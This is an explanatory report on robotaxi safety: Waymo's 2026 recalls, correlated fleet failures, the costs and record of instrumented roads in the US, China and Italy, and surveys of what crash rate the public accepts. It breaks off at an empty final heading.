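Waymo recalled its cars twice in 2026 for driving into closed parts of freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents that led to the first recall, which the company decided on in June. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

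A feed of road closures would probably have kept the cars out in Phoenix, because the highway authority had planned those closures in advance. In the Bay Area, a feed would have helped much less if the software had recognised the cones and steered between them anyway.

Waymo updated the software on 3,871 cars so that they recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved its information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo says its cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, about a month before freeway service resumed, so the earliest trips may have been without passengers.

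The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes three cars entering a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder of Highway 280 as it tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The second recall covers 4,488 cars, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

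Nobody was hurt in the eleven autumn cases of closed lanes, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each case had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of no injuries in all eleven.

On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall of the same 4,488 cars over a defect at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver who loses sight of an officer for a moment would normally remember the instruction. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

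Waymo issued an earlier recall because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA noted in its acknowledgment of the recall that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a stopgap.

### Empty miles and congestion

A robotaxi can also burden a city when nothing has gone wrong. Based on California's figures for July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove about eight miles per ride. If half of those miles were driven without passengers, as Zipper reports for California, each ride involved about four empty miles.

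Whether empty self-driving cars slow other traffic depends on when and where they drive. One crossing a quiet district at 3 am delays nobody. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers while looking for a fare. A stopped car is a more obvious nuisance. If a busy city lane carries 700 cars an hour, a car that blocks it for two minutes holds up about 23 others.

To measure the effect, a city would need to know where the cars stop and for how long. Operators report stoppages to the state, but Waymo claims the details are confidential, and San Francisco has asked the regulator to reject such claims. The blackout is good evidence that stuck robotaxis can delay buses and trams, but it doesn't show that robotaxis make congestion worse on a normal day.

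### What could fix each failure

The ratings in the table are judgments of how many cases each remedy could prevent or quickly end. Better vehicle software could deal with most cases in five of the six rows. A data feed would also help in five rows, but only with some cases.

| Failure | Vehicle software | More remote staff | City data feed | Roadside hardware | Changed public behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
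| Stalling at dark signals | most | some | some | some | little |
| Passing school buses | most | little | some | some | little |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | most | some | some | some | little |
| Misreading police hand signals | most | little | little | little | some |
| Driving into floodwater | most | little | some | some | little |
| Blocking emergency crews | some | some | some | little | some |

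**Vehicle software.** At dark signals, the software can request confirmation less often. A school bus's lights and stop arm are easy to see, and the faulty cars had usually stopped for them before setting off again. Cones and closure signs are also visible. The software has to retain an officer's instruction when a truck drives between the officer and the car, and a car that already slows for water has to stop for it instead. Blocking emergency crews is harder to fix. Software can make a car pull over instead of freezing, but on a narrow street there may be nowhere to go. These entries describe what better software could do, but the second freeway recall shows that Waymo's first attempt at a fix can fail.

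**More remote staff** would shorten the queues at traffic lights that have lost power and let dispatchers get through, as long as the phone network works. They can guide a car out of a closed lane, but usually only after it has driven in. They would do little about school buses, because a larger team can still give wrong answers, as the agent in Michigan did. An officer may change a hand signal before someone in another state has replied, and a car at speed would reach the water before remote staff could respond.

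**City data feeds.** A map of power cuts would show which traffic signals were dead before the first car reached them. A highway authority can publish planned closures, but not a police slowdown that began a minute ago. School districts could share bus routes and times so that the cars avoid them, and flood warnings could close roads on the cars' maps. San Francisco already tells companies which areas to avoid during emergencies. It sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo still blocked the street, so a feed helps only if the company acts on it. A feed can do little about hand signals, because an officer directing traffic after a crash is in the road before anyone has updated the data.

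Backup batteries would keep traffic lights working through at least part of a blackout, which would help human drivers too. A transmitter linked to a bus's stop arm could have given the Waymo the information it requested on 12 January. Radio beacons on traffic cones could report the cones' actual positions, and water sensors could detect flooding at the low spots that flood most often. These devices work only where someone has installed and maintained them, so they are little use for hand signals and emergency scenes, whose locations nobody knows in advance.

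**Changed public behaviour.** Police and firefighters can learn to deal with the cars, and Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by the time of the blackout. But an Austin police lieutenant told WIRED that the cars often fail to respond to hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told his colleagues. The city and Waymo also agree that crews are moving too many of the cars themselves. Atlanta's schools urged bus drivers to take extra care, but a six-year-old getting off a bus can't be expected to watch for robotaxis. Construction workers have to stand where they work, and drivers can't do much about floods. During a blackout people can stay at home, as San Francisco's emergency department advised, but those who have to travel still face dark signals.

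### One failure, many cars

The human-level failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour, so that on average one gets stuck per hour. If the cars get stuck independently, ten or more will get stuck in the same hour about once in a thousand years. If they get stuck only because of a fault they all share, the whole fleet will stop about once every six weeks. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but a couple of tow trucks can handle the independent failures, while 1,000 cars stopping at once would overwhelm any city.

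Statisticians describe the difference with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If *N* cars each have a chance *p* of being stuck, the variance of the number stuck, *K*, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

In the example, the variance is about 1 when the correlation ρ is 0, about 51 when ρ is only 0.05, and about 1,000 when ρ is 1. With any fixed correlation above zero, doubling a large fleet roughly quadruples the variance. This supports SFMTA's request for stricter emergency planning requirements for companies with larger fleets.

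Human drivers don't fail independently either. Snow can stop thousands of them in an afternoon. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Carroll, a city emergency official, told supervisors "the streets just kind of went into gridlock" when the city lost power. A human benchmark for blackouts is therefore possible in principle. Analysts would count the minutes that human-driven cars block ambulances at junctions where the signals are out, divide by the number of human-driven cars on the road, and do the same for robotaxis. But SFMTA says the city's records exist to run its services and can't easily be used to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage.

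A human benchmark is easier to build for school buses, since cameras on the buses can record who stops and who doesn't. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that illegally passed the bus had human drivers. But a fleet could illegally pass buses half as often as people do and still have a fault, hidden by the average, that makes every one of its cars drive on in the same situation.

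Shared software also lets companies correct faults faster, as Waymo's 12-day update for school buses shows. But the original fault had spread to the fleet the same way, about a month after the date of the August release. Companies can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few cars first and waiting, although a rare fault may not show up until the whole fleet has the update.

A "human-level" standard is therefore meaningful for these failures, but it isn't enough. A city also needs to limit how many cars can fail at once and how long it takes to clear them. Electric utilities already report how often their customers lose power and for how long, and a robotaxi company could do the same for its stoppages. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans, test them in exercises with the city and revise them as their fleets grow.

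Smith also wants a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for the safe stop a car should reach when it can't continue. He says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

A city could also avoid depending on one operator. If three companies each ran a third of its robotaxis, a fault in one company's software would stop at most a third of them. A phone network outage could still stop all three fleets, so each would need cars that can get out of the road without remote help.

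## What instrumented roads have cost and delivered

A transmitter on a school bus or a sensor above a row of parked vans helps a driverless car only if somebody has bought, installed and maintained it. Governments have been trying to build roads with this kind of equipment for more than thirty years and have mostly produced demonstrations so far.

### Magnets in Interstate 15

In 1991 Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to develop an automated highway and have the first one running by the end of 1997. According to The Drive, the purpose was to relieve congestion. The National Automated Highway System Consortium had formed by 1994 to do the work, and in August 1997 it held a four-day demonstration on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 north of San Diego. More than 500 people attended the opening, according to The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997).

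Roads & Bridges' *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego* describes magnets in the pavement every metre, more than 12,000 in each lane. Sensors under a car measured how far it had drifted from the line of magnets, and a computer steered it back. Magnets work in the dark and under snow and don't fade like paint, but they can't detect a stalled truck.

The steering worked when researchers from California PATH, a state research programme, ran eight Buick LeSabres close together at highway speed with passengers aboard. Driving this close together would let a lane carry more cars. If eight cars, each five metres long, travel six metres apart, with 60 metres between one group and the next, each group takes up 142 metres of road. At 100 km/h, the lane carries about 5,600 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 with human drivers. But a highway authority gets that increase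 only if it reserves the lane for equipped cars, and almost nobody owned one in 1997.

Other cars at the same event didn't need the magnets. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* lists cars that found the lane with cameras and others that followed a radar-reflective strip. Carnegie Mellon University led a demonstration of cars that relied on their own sensors and could mix with ordinary traffic.

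The transportation department withdrew its support soon afterwards. Its budget was tight, and it preferred driver aids such as collision warnings, which could reach ordinary cars much sooner. No automated highway opened to the public. The demonstration had shown that the engineering was feasible, but it left open who would buy the first car or pay for the first hundred miles of road.

### Twenty-seven years of car radio

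American planners turned from steering cars to sending them messages. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for DSRC, a short-range radio system that cars and roadside units would use to exchange warnings.

The federal government selected New York City, Wyoming and Tampa for pilots in 2015 and put $42 million into them, according to USDOT's *Augment Roadside Units with More Traditional ITS Technologies* (2025). One of the few published results comes from Tampa, where the expressway authority estimated that a warning system had prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes. That is encouraging, but it is an estimate of crashes avoided rather than a comparison of crashes before and after.

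Arguments for V2X often cite a much larger number, NHTSA's 2017 estimate that two applications could prevent between 439,000 and 615,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year. The estimate assumes nationwide adoption, and it is poor evidence for roadside equipment because both applications use messages between cars. NHTSA had proposed requiring radios for these messages in new cars, but LAist reports that the agency dropped the idea during the first Trump administration. The agency formally withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

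By then the FCC had taken back most of the spectrum. In 2020 it gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and told road users of the remaining 30 to switch to C-V2X, which is based on mobile phone technology and can't communicate with DSRC. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) explains that the planned services had not materialised in 20 years and that other technology could provide many of the same safety features or already did. The commission put the benefits of the change at $17.2 billion.

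Road agencies objected to the smaller band. GAO (2022), Congress's auditor, recorded the transportation department's concern that it could keep the technology from delivering its safety benefits. The Institute of Transportation Engineers told the FCC that advanced uses, including "collective perception messages", would probably be lost. Those messages would provide the most distinctive benefit of an instrumented road, because they carry the object lists that would alert a car to a pedestrian behind a van. The FCC replied that 30 megahertz is enough for basic safety messages and that the industry should test the limits of that band before asking for more.

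The owners of the old radios also have to replace them at their own expense. Utah's transport department wanted the makers and users of the new Wi-Fi devices to pay, but the FCC refused to order any reimbursement. According to FCC (2025), the last DSRC roadside units must stop transmitting on 14 December 2026.

USDOT published *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, a national plan for the new system, in August 2024. Its main targets are in the table.

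| Target | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | all of it |
| Junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Cars with the radio | two carmakers committed | 5 models | 20 models |

The targets for roads are far more ambitious than those for cars. The plan could meet all its targets and still leave most American car buyers with no model to buy that uses the signals. It has no mandate or dedicated funding, and it acknowledges that carmakers may disagree about whether the radios are a good investment. John Bozzella, who heads their trade group, called the plan "the reset button" and blamed slow progress on uncertain regulation.

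Two years later, the flagship federal programme is still proving that the equipment works. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes the $60 million programme, which has sites in Texas, Utah and Arizona. Texas and Utah held their readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026, and Arizona's was planned for later in the year. The first two showed traffic lights clearing the way for emergency vehicles, warnings about running red lights, and pedestrian detection. Cars with factory-integrated equipment took part, which is progress because earlier projects relied heavily on units added after purchase. When a storm in Texas made the lights hard for drivers to see, the radio kept transmitting their colour.

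Instrumented roads are still at an early stage. In Arizona, Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, received $19.6 million to connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units with about 400 buses, emergency vehicles and trucks. Waymo already runs more than 500 robotaxis around Phoenix without those connections, a larger fleet than the county's project covers.

It is also hard to tell how close the country is to its 2028 targets. The department released a prototype of its first national map of V2X sites in spring 2026 and was still checking the data, according to USDOT's *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026).

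### Beijing's price per junction

China has gone further, with much more public money. Five ministries invited cities to apply for vehicle-road-cloud pilots in January 2024 and chose 20 cities and groups of cities six months later. About a month later, Liu and Qin (2024), in *'Vehicle-Road-Cloud' Integration Paves the Way for Autonomous Driving*, put the planned investment at more than 30 billion yuan, or over $4 billion. Local governments lead construction of the roadside equipment and cloud platforms, but whether cars can use them depends mostly on carmakers and buyers.

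Beijing started earlier, in its south-eastern district of Yizhuang, where it equipped 304 junctions across 60 square kilometres. It is now extending the network to its outer districts. A tender plan published on 7 July 2026 budgets 835 million yuan for 1,512 junctions across 630 square kilometres in five of them, according to Eastmoney's *北京投46亿布局16区域 “车路云一体化”迎“全链路”利好* (2026).

That works out at about 1.3 million yuan per square kilometre, or 552,000 yuan (roughly $80,000) per junction. The price per junction is the better guide for another city because junction density varies so much. Miyun, a rural district, has fewer than one of the planned junctions per square kilometre, while Yizhuang has five. At the same price per junction, equipping a square kilometre would cost about 430,000 yuan in Miyun and 2.8 million in Yizhuang.

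These figures come from a budget set before any company had bid, so the final price may differ. They also cover only construction, and the city will have to pay for electricity, data links, cleaning, repairs, security updates, staff and eventually new equipment. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *车路云一体化路侧智能基础设施 第5部分* proposes a maintenance standard for roadside equipment, partly because the city must maintain so many kinds of device, including cameras and several types of radar.

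If upkeep costs 10% of the purchase price each year and the equipment lasts eight years, maintaining and replacing it across the five districts would cost roughly 188 million yuan a year, or 124,000 yuan per junction. After four and a half years, the city would have spent or set aside as much as it paid to build the network.

American figures support the same conclusion. One roadside radio costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000, and upgrading existing systems adds more than $20,000 per location, according to USDOT's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025). USDOT's *Estimated annual DSRC site operations, maintenance and replacement costs* (2014) gives a range of $1,950 to $3,050 a year per site. At that rate, ten years of upkeep and replacement would cost several times as much as the first radio. An American junction still costs less to equip than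 one in Beijing, probably because Beijing is also buying sensors and computers.

Beijing published eight such plans within three weeks, worth 4.59 billion yuan across 16 areas. So the city is still committed to instrumented roads in 2026, which counts against the view that better cars have already made them obsolete.

### Whether anyone uses the data

Pony.ai's driverless cars in Beijing's demonstration zone receive data about traffic lights and blind spots from roadside equipment, according to the AI-generated digest that the magazine Caixin publishes with Liu and Qin's article. The digest also reports that Momenta, another Chinese developer, considers such equipment helpful but not essential, and too expensive and complicated to depend on.

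Companies that use data from Beijing's network don't necessarily need it. Pony.ai and Apollo Go have both expanded to the Gulf, where they can't count on a similar network, so their software has to be able to drive without one. Nobody has published a trial showing how much the data helps, though Pony.ai could run one in Yizhuang within weeks.

Ordinary carmakers have been slower. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that the industry aims by the end of 2026 to fit V2X radios in more than half of new cars and to have at least one production model that uses vehicle-road-cloud data. One model is a very modest target after a commitment of tens of billions of yuan, and it suggests that most carmakers weren't planning to use the data at all. Shanghai's official report on connected cars, from January 2026, announces an expressway V2X service for production cars. The city says it is the first in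 China, but the launch doesn't show how many drivers use it.

Poor standardisation is part of the reason, because a carmaker would have had to adapt its software to each city. In June 2024, Guo Xingrong, the technology chief of a company that builds these systems, complained in China Securities Journal (2024) that cities had installed fragmented equipment with no common design. Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University engineer and one of the programme's leading advocates, said the work was still at an early stage and much of it was disputed. China only finished drafting a common grading standard for urban roadside equipment in January 2026, well after the pilot cities had begun to buy it, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The draft lists ten uses as ready, including traffic light information and automatic emergency manoeuvres.

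### Naples and Michigan

Two Western projects have more modest aims. In June 2026, Italy's transport ministry certified the Naples ring road as the country's first "Smart Road" (Euronews, *Naples ring road is Italy's first smart road*, 2026). It has cameras, sensors and antennas that communicate with connected cars. Of the road's services, its operator most heavily promotes a suggested speed that changes with the traffic (Williams, *Autostrade per l'Italia, Giana*, 2026). If many drivers follow it, fewer will brake suddenly at the back of a queue.

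The operator's chief executive, Arrigo Giana, spoke about the road in Rome that November. He put spending at 3.3 billion euros over 18 months, but that covered maintenance, construction and technology across the whole company. He also cited a survey in which 77% of Italians thought connected motorways were safer. The ring road's own cameras could provide better evidence than opinion, by measuring speeds, queues and crashes before and after the service began.

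Michigan uses part of Interstate 94 near Detroit as a test corridor. Federal and state engineers planned demonstrations there for a June 2026 trade conference, to show that cars could receive the same messages from several suppliers' equipment, whether by direct radio or over the phone network. Such demonstrations test compatibility, which the old American system and the early Chinese pilots lacked, but not whether journeys are safer or quicker. Until Naples or Michigan publishes measurements of safety or travel time, neither project is evidence for or against equipping other highways.

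### Why nobody wants to go first

A roadside message helps only when an equipped car passes an equipped junction. If *p* is the share of traffic that can use the messages and *q* is the share of junctions that send them, weighted by how busy they are, then the share of junction crossings that benefit is

$$B = p \times q$$

If a quarter of junctions and 2% of cars are equipped with radios, only one crossing in 200 benefits. A city that doubles its spending on junctions raises that to one in 100. At 2% of cars, messages between cars help even less often, because both cars need the radio. The share of encounters that benefit is *p* × *p*, where *p* is the share of cars equipped.

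Cars also last a long time. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and have roughly 290 million on the road. If half of new vehicles had the radio from 2028, about 22% of all vehicles would have it by 2036. Even if the national plan met its 2036 target for junctions in big cities, under a fifth of vehicle crossings there would benefit.

In the estimate for Beijing's outer districts, each junction costs 124,000 yuan a year, or 340 yuan a day. Suppose 20,000 vehicles pass the junction each day, which is generous for some of these districts, and a typical trip crosses ten such junctions.

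| Share of vehicles using the data | Cost each time one passes | Cost of a ten-junction trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 yuan | 170 yuan |
| 1% | 1.7 yuan | 17 yuan |
| 10% | 0.17 yuan | 1.7 yuan |
| 50% | 0.03 yuan | 0.3 yuan |

At 1% usage, the roadside equipment could cost about as much per trip as a short taxi fare, but it costs almost nothing per trip at 50%. The same network can therefore be a terrible or very good investment, depending on decisions the city doesn't make.

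Carmakers have good reasons to wait. A company that sells a car nationwide has to make it safe in towns with no roadside equipment, so it can't leave out any of the car's own sensors. That removes most of what Chinese planners hoped to save by sharing sensors at junctions. The radio is then an extra cost, $2,000 to $3,000 per vehicle in the 2025 American estimate. Factory fitting should be much cheaper, but even at $100 each, radios for 16 million vehicles a year would cost $1.6 billion. Buyers would get little benefit from them in the first few years.

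A robotaxi company is a better first customer for roadside data than a carmaker. It drives in a few cities, so it could benefit from one city's network without waiting for the rest of the country, and a single contract could cover its whole fleet. This may be why Pony.ai uses the data and so few carmakers do. But a fleet of a thousand cars is a tiny share of a large city's traffic, which puts it near the top of the table. A company that depended on roadside data would also find it harder to expand into the next city.

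Governments can break the deadlock by making the radios compulsory, as NHTSA once proposed, or by starting with vehicles they own. Maricopa County's choice of buses and emergency vehicles is sensible because an ambulance that can turn the lights green saves time at the first equipped junction, even if no other vehicle in the city has a radio.

The cheapest way around the problem is to send less urgent information over the phone network. Many new cars already connect to it, as do drivers' phones, so a feed of road closures can reach a large share of traffic on its first day without new radios in cars or along the road. The network's delay is too unpredictable for a warning that a child is about to run into the road.

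### Who pays and who benefits

Taxpayers fund most road equipment, but drivers pay for it on toll roads such as the Naples ring. Whether taxpayer funding is fair depends largely on how much of the benefit goes to people who never ride in a driverless car.

| Measure | Benefit to everyone else | Extra benefit to driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired surfaces and bright lane markings | large and immediate | some |
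| Green lights for ambulances and buses | large, for patients and passengers | little |
| Feed of closures and roadworks | large, through navigation apps | large |
| Suggested speeds | some, if many drivers comply | some |
| Radio signal from traffic lights | some, for drivers with the radio | some, mainly when a camera's view is poor |
| Warnings of hidden pedestrians | large for the pedestrians, but only near equipped cars | large |
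| Magnets or other guidance in the pavement | almost none | now little |

Road repairs are the easiest to justify because everyone benefits. *A new look at autonomous-vehicle infrastructure*, an older McKinsey article, reports that only 41% of American roads met the standard for a "good ride". It recommends repainting poorly marked streets with reflective lines six inches wide.

It is harder to decide who should pay for warnings about hidden pedestrians. The pedestrian benefits most and pays nothing extra, which is a good argument for public funding. But the city then pays for the sensor, while the robotaxi company gets faster trips, fewer claims and a better safety record. Charging the company for each use would be fair, but at low usage the charge would be so high that the company would slow down near parked vans instead of paying.

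The FCC's decision was expected to benefit Wi-Fi users and the companies that supply them, but state and local agencies had to replace the old radios they had bought in good faith. Any agency that considers buying the new ones will remember that. American states are now pooling money for a study of connected vehicles led by Georgia, as described in AASHTO Journal's *Georgia DOT to Lead National Connected Vehicle Study*. This spreads the cost of the research, though it can't protect them from another change of standard.

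### Do cars outgrow the equipment?

Skorup and Hamilton predicted that advances in cars would make smart streets obsolete before cities finished building them. They were right about guidance equipment. In 1997, magnets in the road kept cars in their lanes. Cars can now stay in their lanes using cameras, lidar and maps, without equipment embedded in the road.

DSRC fits their prediction less well. The FCC cited other technology that already provided some of the planned features, but the radios failed mainly because hardly anyone used them, a rival radio system appeared and Wi-Fi needed the spectrum. Even a car with perfect cameras could still have used a message sent from around a corner. Equipment can become obsolete because of a regulator's decision or a better transmitter, even if cars don't improve.

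Slow construction makes this more likely. Suppose a city equips 10% of its junctions each year with units that last eight years. Unless it also replaces old units, it will never have more than 80% working at once, because the first will fail before the last are installed. The national plan has the same problem. Sites built to meet the 2028 target will be at least eight years old in 2036, and the 2014 federal estimate assumes replacement every five to ten years. To keep 85% of junctions working with eight-year equipment, cities would have to install or replace equipment at more than a tenth of their junctions every year, indefinitely.

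Sensors that cover blind spots are the strongest exception to the prediction, but they have the weakest record of results so far. Beijing has had hundreds of equipped junctions for several years, is buying equipment for many more, and has driverless cars on the same streets. Other cities would learn more from a proper trial there than from another highway demonstration.

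## What failure rate the public and the law will accept

If cities leave most roads as they are, people will have to accept the crashes driverless cars still have. How many crashes they seem willing to accept depends on whether you look at surveys, experiments or what people and governments do after something goes wrong. Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, but Waymo's passengers took 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026. Governments have halted services after failures that hurt nobody, but they let one continue after its car hit a child.

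### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, concluded from a survey in China that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and 499 gave usable answers. Each person was randomly assigned to read about either ordinary traffic or a future in which self-driving cars did all daily transport. Everyone then rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. The researchers inferred their figure from these ratings rather than asking people for it directly.

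The share of respondents who found a risk easy to accept, or fully accepted it, fell steadily as the risk rose. The researchers fitted one curve for human-driven traffic and one for self-driving traffic, then compared the risks that equal shares of respondents would accept. Half would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars. Across a range of acceptance rates, the risk accepted from human drivers was on average 4.7 times the risk accepted from self-driving cars.

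In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and also analysed injuries and property damage. The table compares their ratios with Waymo's record.

| Outcome | China | South Korea | Waymo against average drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 4.7 times as safe | 5.5 times | too few miles to tell |
| Injury | 2.4 times | 4.0 times | about 5.6 times |
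| Property damage | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | about 8 times, from insurance claims |

If these answers applied to American streets, Waymo's cars would already be safe enough, except perhaps in their rate of deaths. But neither sample was representative of its country, and people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

The absolute figures are less useful than the ratios. China's road death rate was about 188 per million people a year, 90 times the rate that half the respondents said they would accept from human drivers. People evidently live with far more danger than they call acceptable. The ratios are less affected by this gap because both groups answered the same artificial question.

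The team then tested the result on 120 young South Koreans, who read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as other students had accepted a human taxi driver's. This suggests that five times as safe is enough, but a smaller margin might also be enough, since nobody read about a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

### People who think they drive better than average

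In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons behind such demands. In their first survey, they asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than average a ride-hailing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's crashes, the safety level in RAND's early-launch scenario.

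The respondents also estimated what share of crashes would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving higher demanded safer self-driving cars.

That answer is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose one driver in ten crashes ten times as often as each of the other nine. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times a good driver's, so nine drivers in ten could correctly say that 47% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. Switching to a car that only matched the average would nearly double those drivers' risk of crashing.

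A second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers, so it is much better evidence of overconfidence. Only half of all drivers can be in the safer half, but the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of American drivers.

If overconfidence caused the high demands, making people more modest should lower them. Shariff and colleagues tested this in May 2018 with 1,925 people recruited online. They told half of them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those participants ranked their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and demanded less of human drivers, but the change in what they demanded of self-driving cars was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Uber's test car had killed Elaine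 Herzberg two months earlier, which may have raised the figure for self-driving cars.

A newer poll also suggests that overconfidence is a small part of the explanation. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American citizens in May whether a driverless car or one driven by a person was currently safer to ride in. Compared with "a car driven by you", 8% chose the driverless car and 72% chose themselves. Compared with "a car driven by an average person", 7% chose the driverless car and 65% chose the average person. If people distrusted the cars mainly because they overrated themselves, many more would have preferred the driverless car to the average driver.

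People who see worse driving around them don't rate AI drivers much higher either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor*, analysed a Pew survey of 5,410 Americans from August 2024. Respondents rated how serious speeding, drunk driving, phone use and three other driving problems were in their communities, and said whether AI would be better or worse than a human at driving someone from one place to another. Among people with the same general view of AI, those who reported worse local driving rated AI drivers slightly higher. But people who reported worse driving also tended to be more worried about AI in general, which lowered their opinion of AI drivers, and the two effects nearly cancelled. A single survey can't establish cause, but this one gives advocates such as Slotkin a reason to doubt that stressing the deaths human drivers cause will win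 people over.

Trust may be more important. In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese and 273 South Korean students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. In both countries, students trusted the self-driving car about one point less on a ten-point scale, and this statistically accounted for part of their reluctance to accept its risk. They may have doubted that the two were equally safe, or wanted something besides a low crash rate, such as a driver who could explain what had happened.

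### The surveys of 2026

In most of the large surveys published in 2026, people answered questions about how comfortable or safe they would feel, not about what crash rate they would accept. Their answers mix what they want with what they believe about the cars.

*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (MyNewsLA, 2026). Ipsos (2026) covered 31 countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers that national teams collected from about 42,000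 adults in 29 countries between late 2022 and early 2026.

| Survey | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop, US | comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Batur and Pendyala, US | comfort riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| YouGov, US | how safe they would feel as a passenger | 29% safe, 61% unsafe |
| MyNewsLA, Los Angeles County | safety from crashes | 9% safe |
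| Ipsos, 31 countries | feeling safe riding in a self-driving car | 36% safe, 36% unsafe |
| Bautista and colleagues, 29 countries | comfort being transported in a driverless car, from 0 to 10 | 57% chose 0 to 3 |

The two international results differ partly because the surveys covered different countries and asked about different feelings. Ipsos found that 45% of people in its Asia-Pacific countries would feel safe. Bautista and colleagues also found the Japanese and South Koreans more comfortable than most, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's views.

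Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In October 2025, 85% of the 1,000 British adults YouGov polled said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if price and convenience were the same. Londoners are mostly uncomfortable too, though YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tend to expect the cars to be as safe as human drivers one day.

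*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) reuses a survey of 18,603 licensed drivers in 17 countries from an EU-funded project. The drivers read about cars that drive themselves in some conditions but require a person to take over on request. Their intention to use such a car depended mainly on whether they expected it to be useful and enjoyable and whether people around them would approve. Age and gender mattered little. Because these cars still need a driver, the study can't establish how safe a car with nobody at the wheel would have to be.

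In a British survey reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 3.7% of respondents would use a self-driving car slightly less safe than a careful and competent human driver, 36.8% would use one equally safe, 56.5% one slightly safer, and about three-quarters one much safer. In another British survey, from February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of self-driving cars was almost twice as high if the cars would cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 10% as it was if they would not change it.

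These people asked for much less than a fourfold improvement, though a careful driver is already safer than the average one. The format of the questions may explain some of the difference from Shariff's results, since people may ask for more safety when they set a slider that runs to 100% than when they say yes or no to a described car. A safety figure can persuade people only if they believe it, and only 7% of Americans in YouGov's poll thought a driverless car was now safer than an average person's driving.

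### Does riding in one change people's minds?

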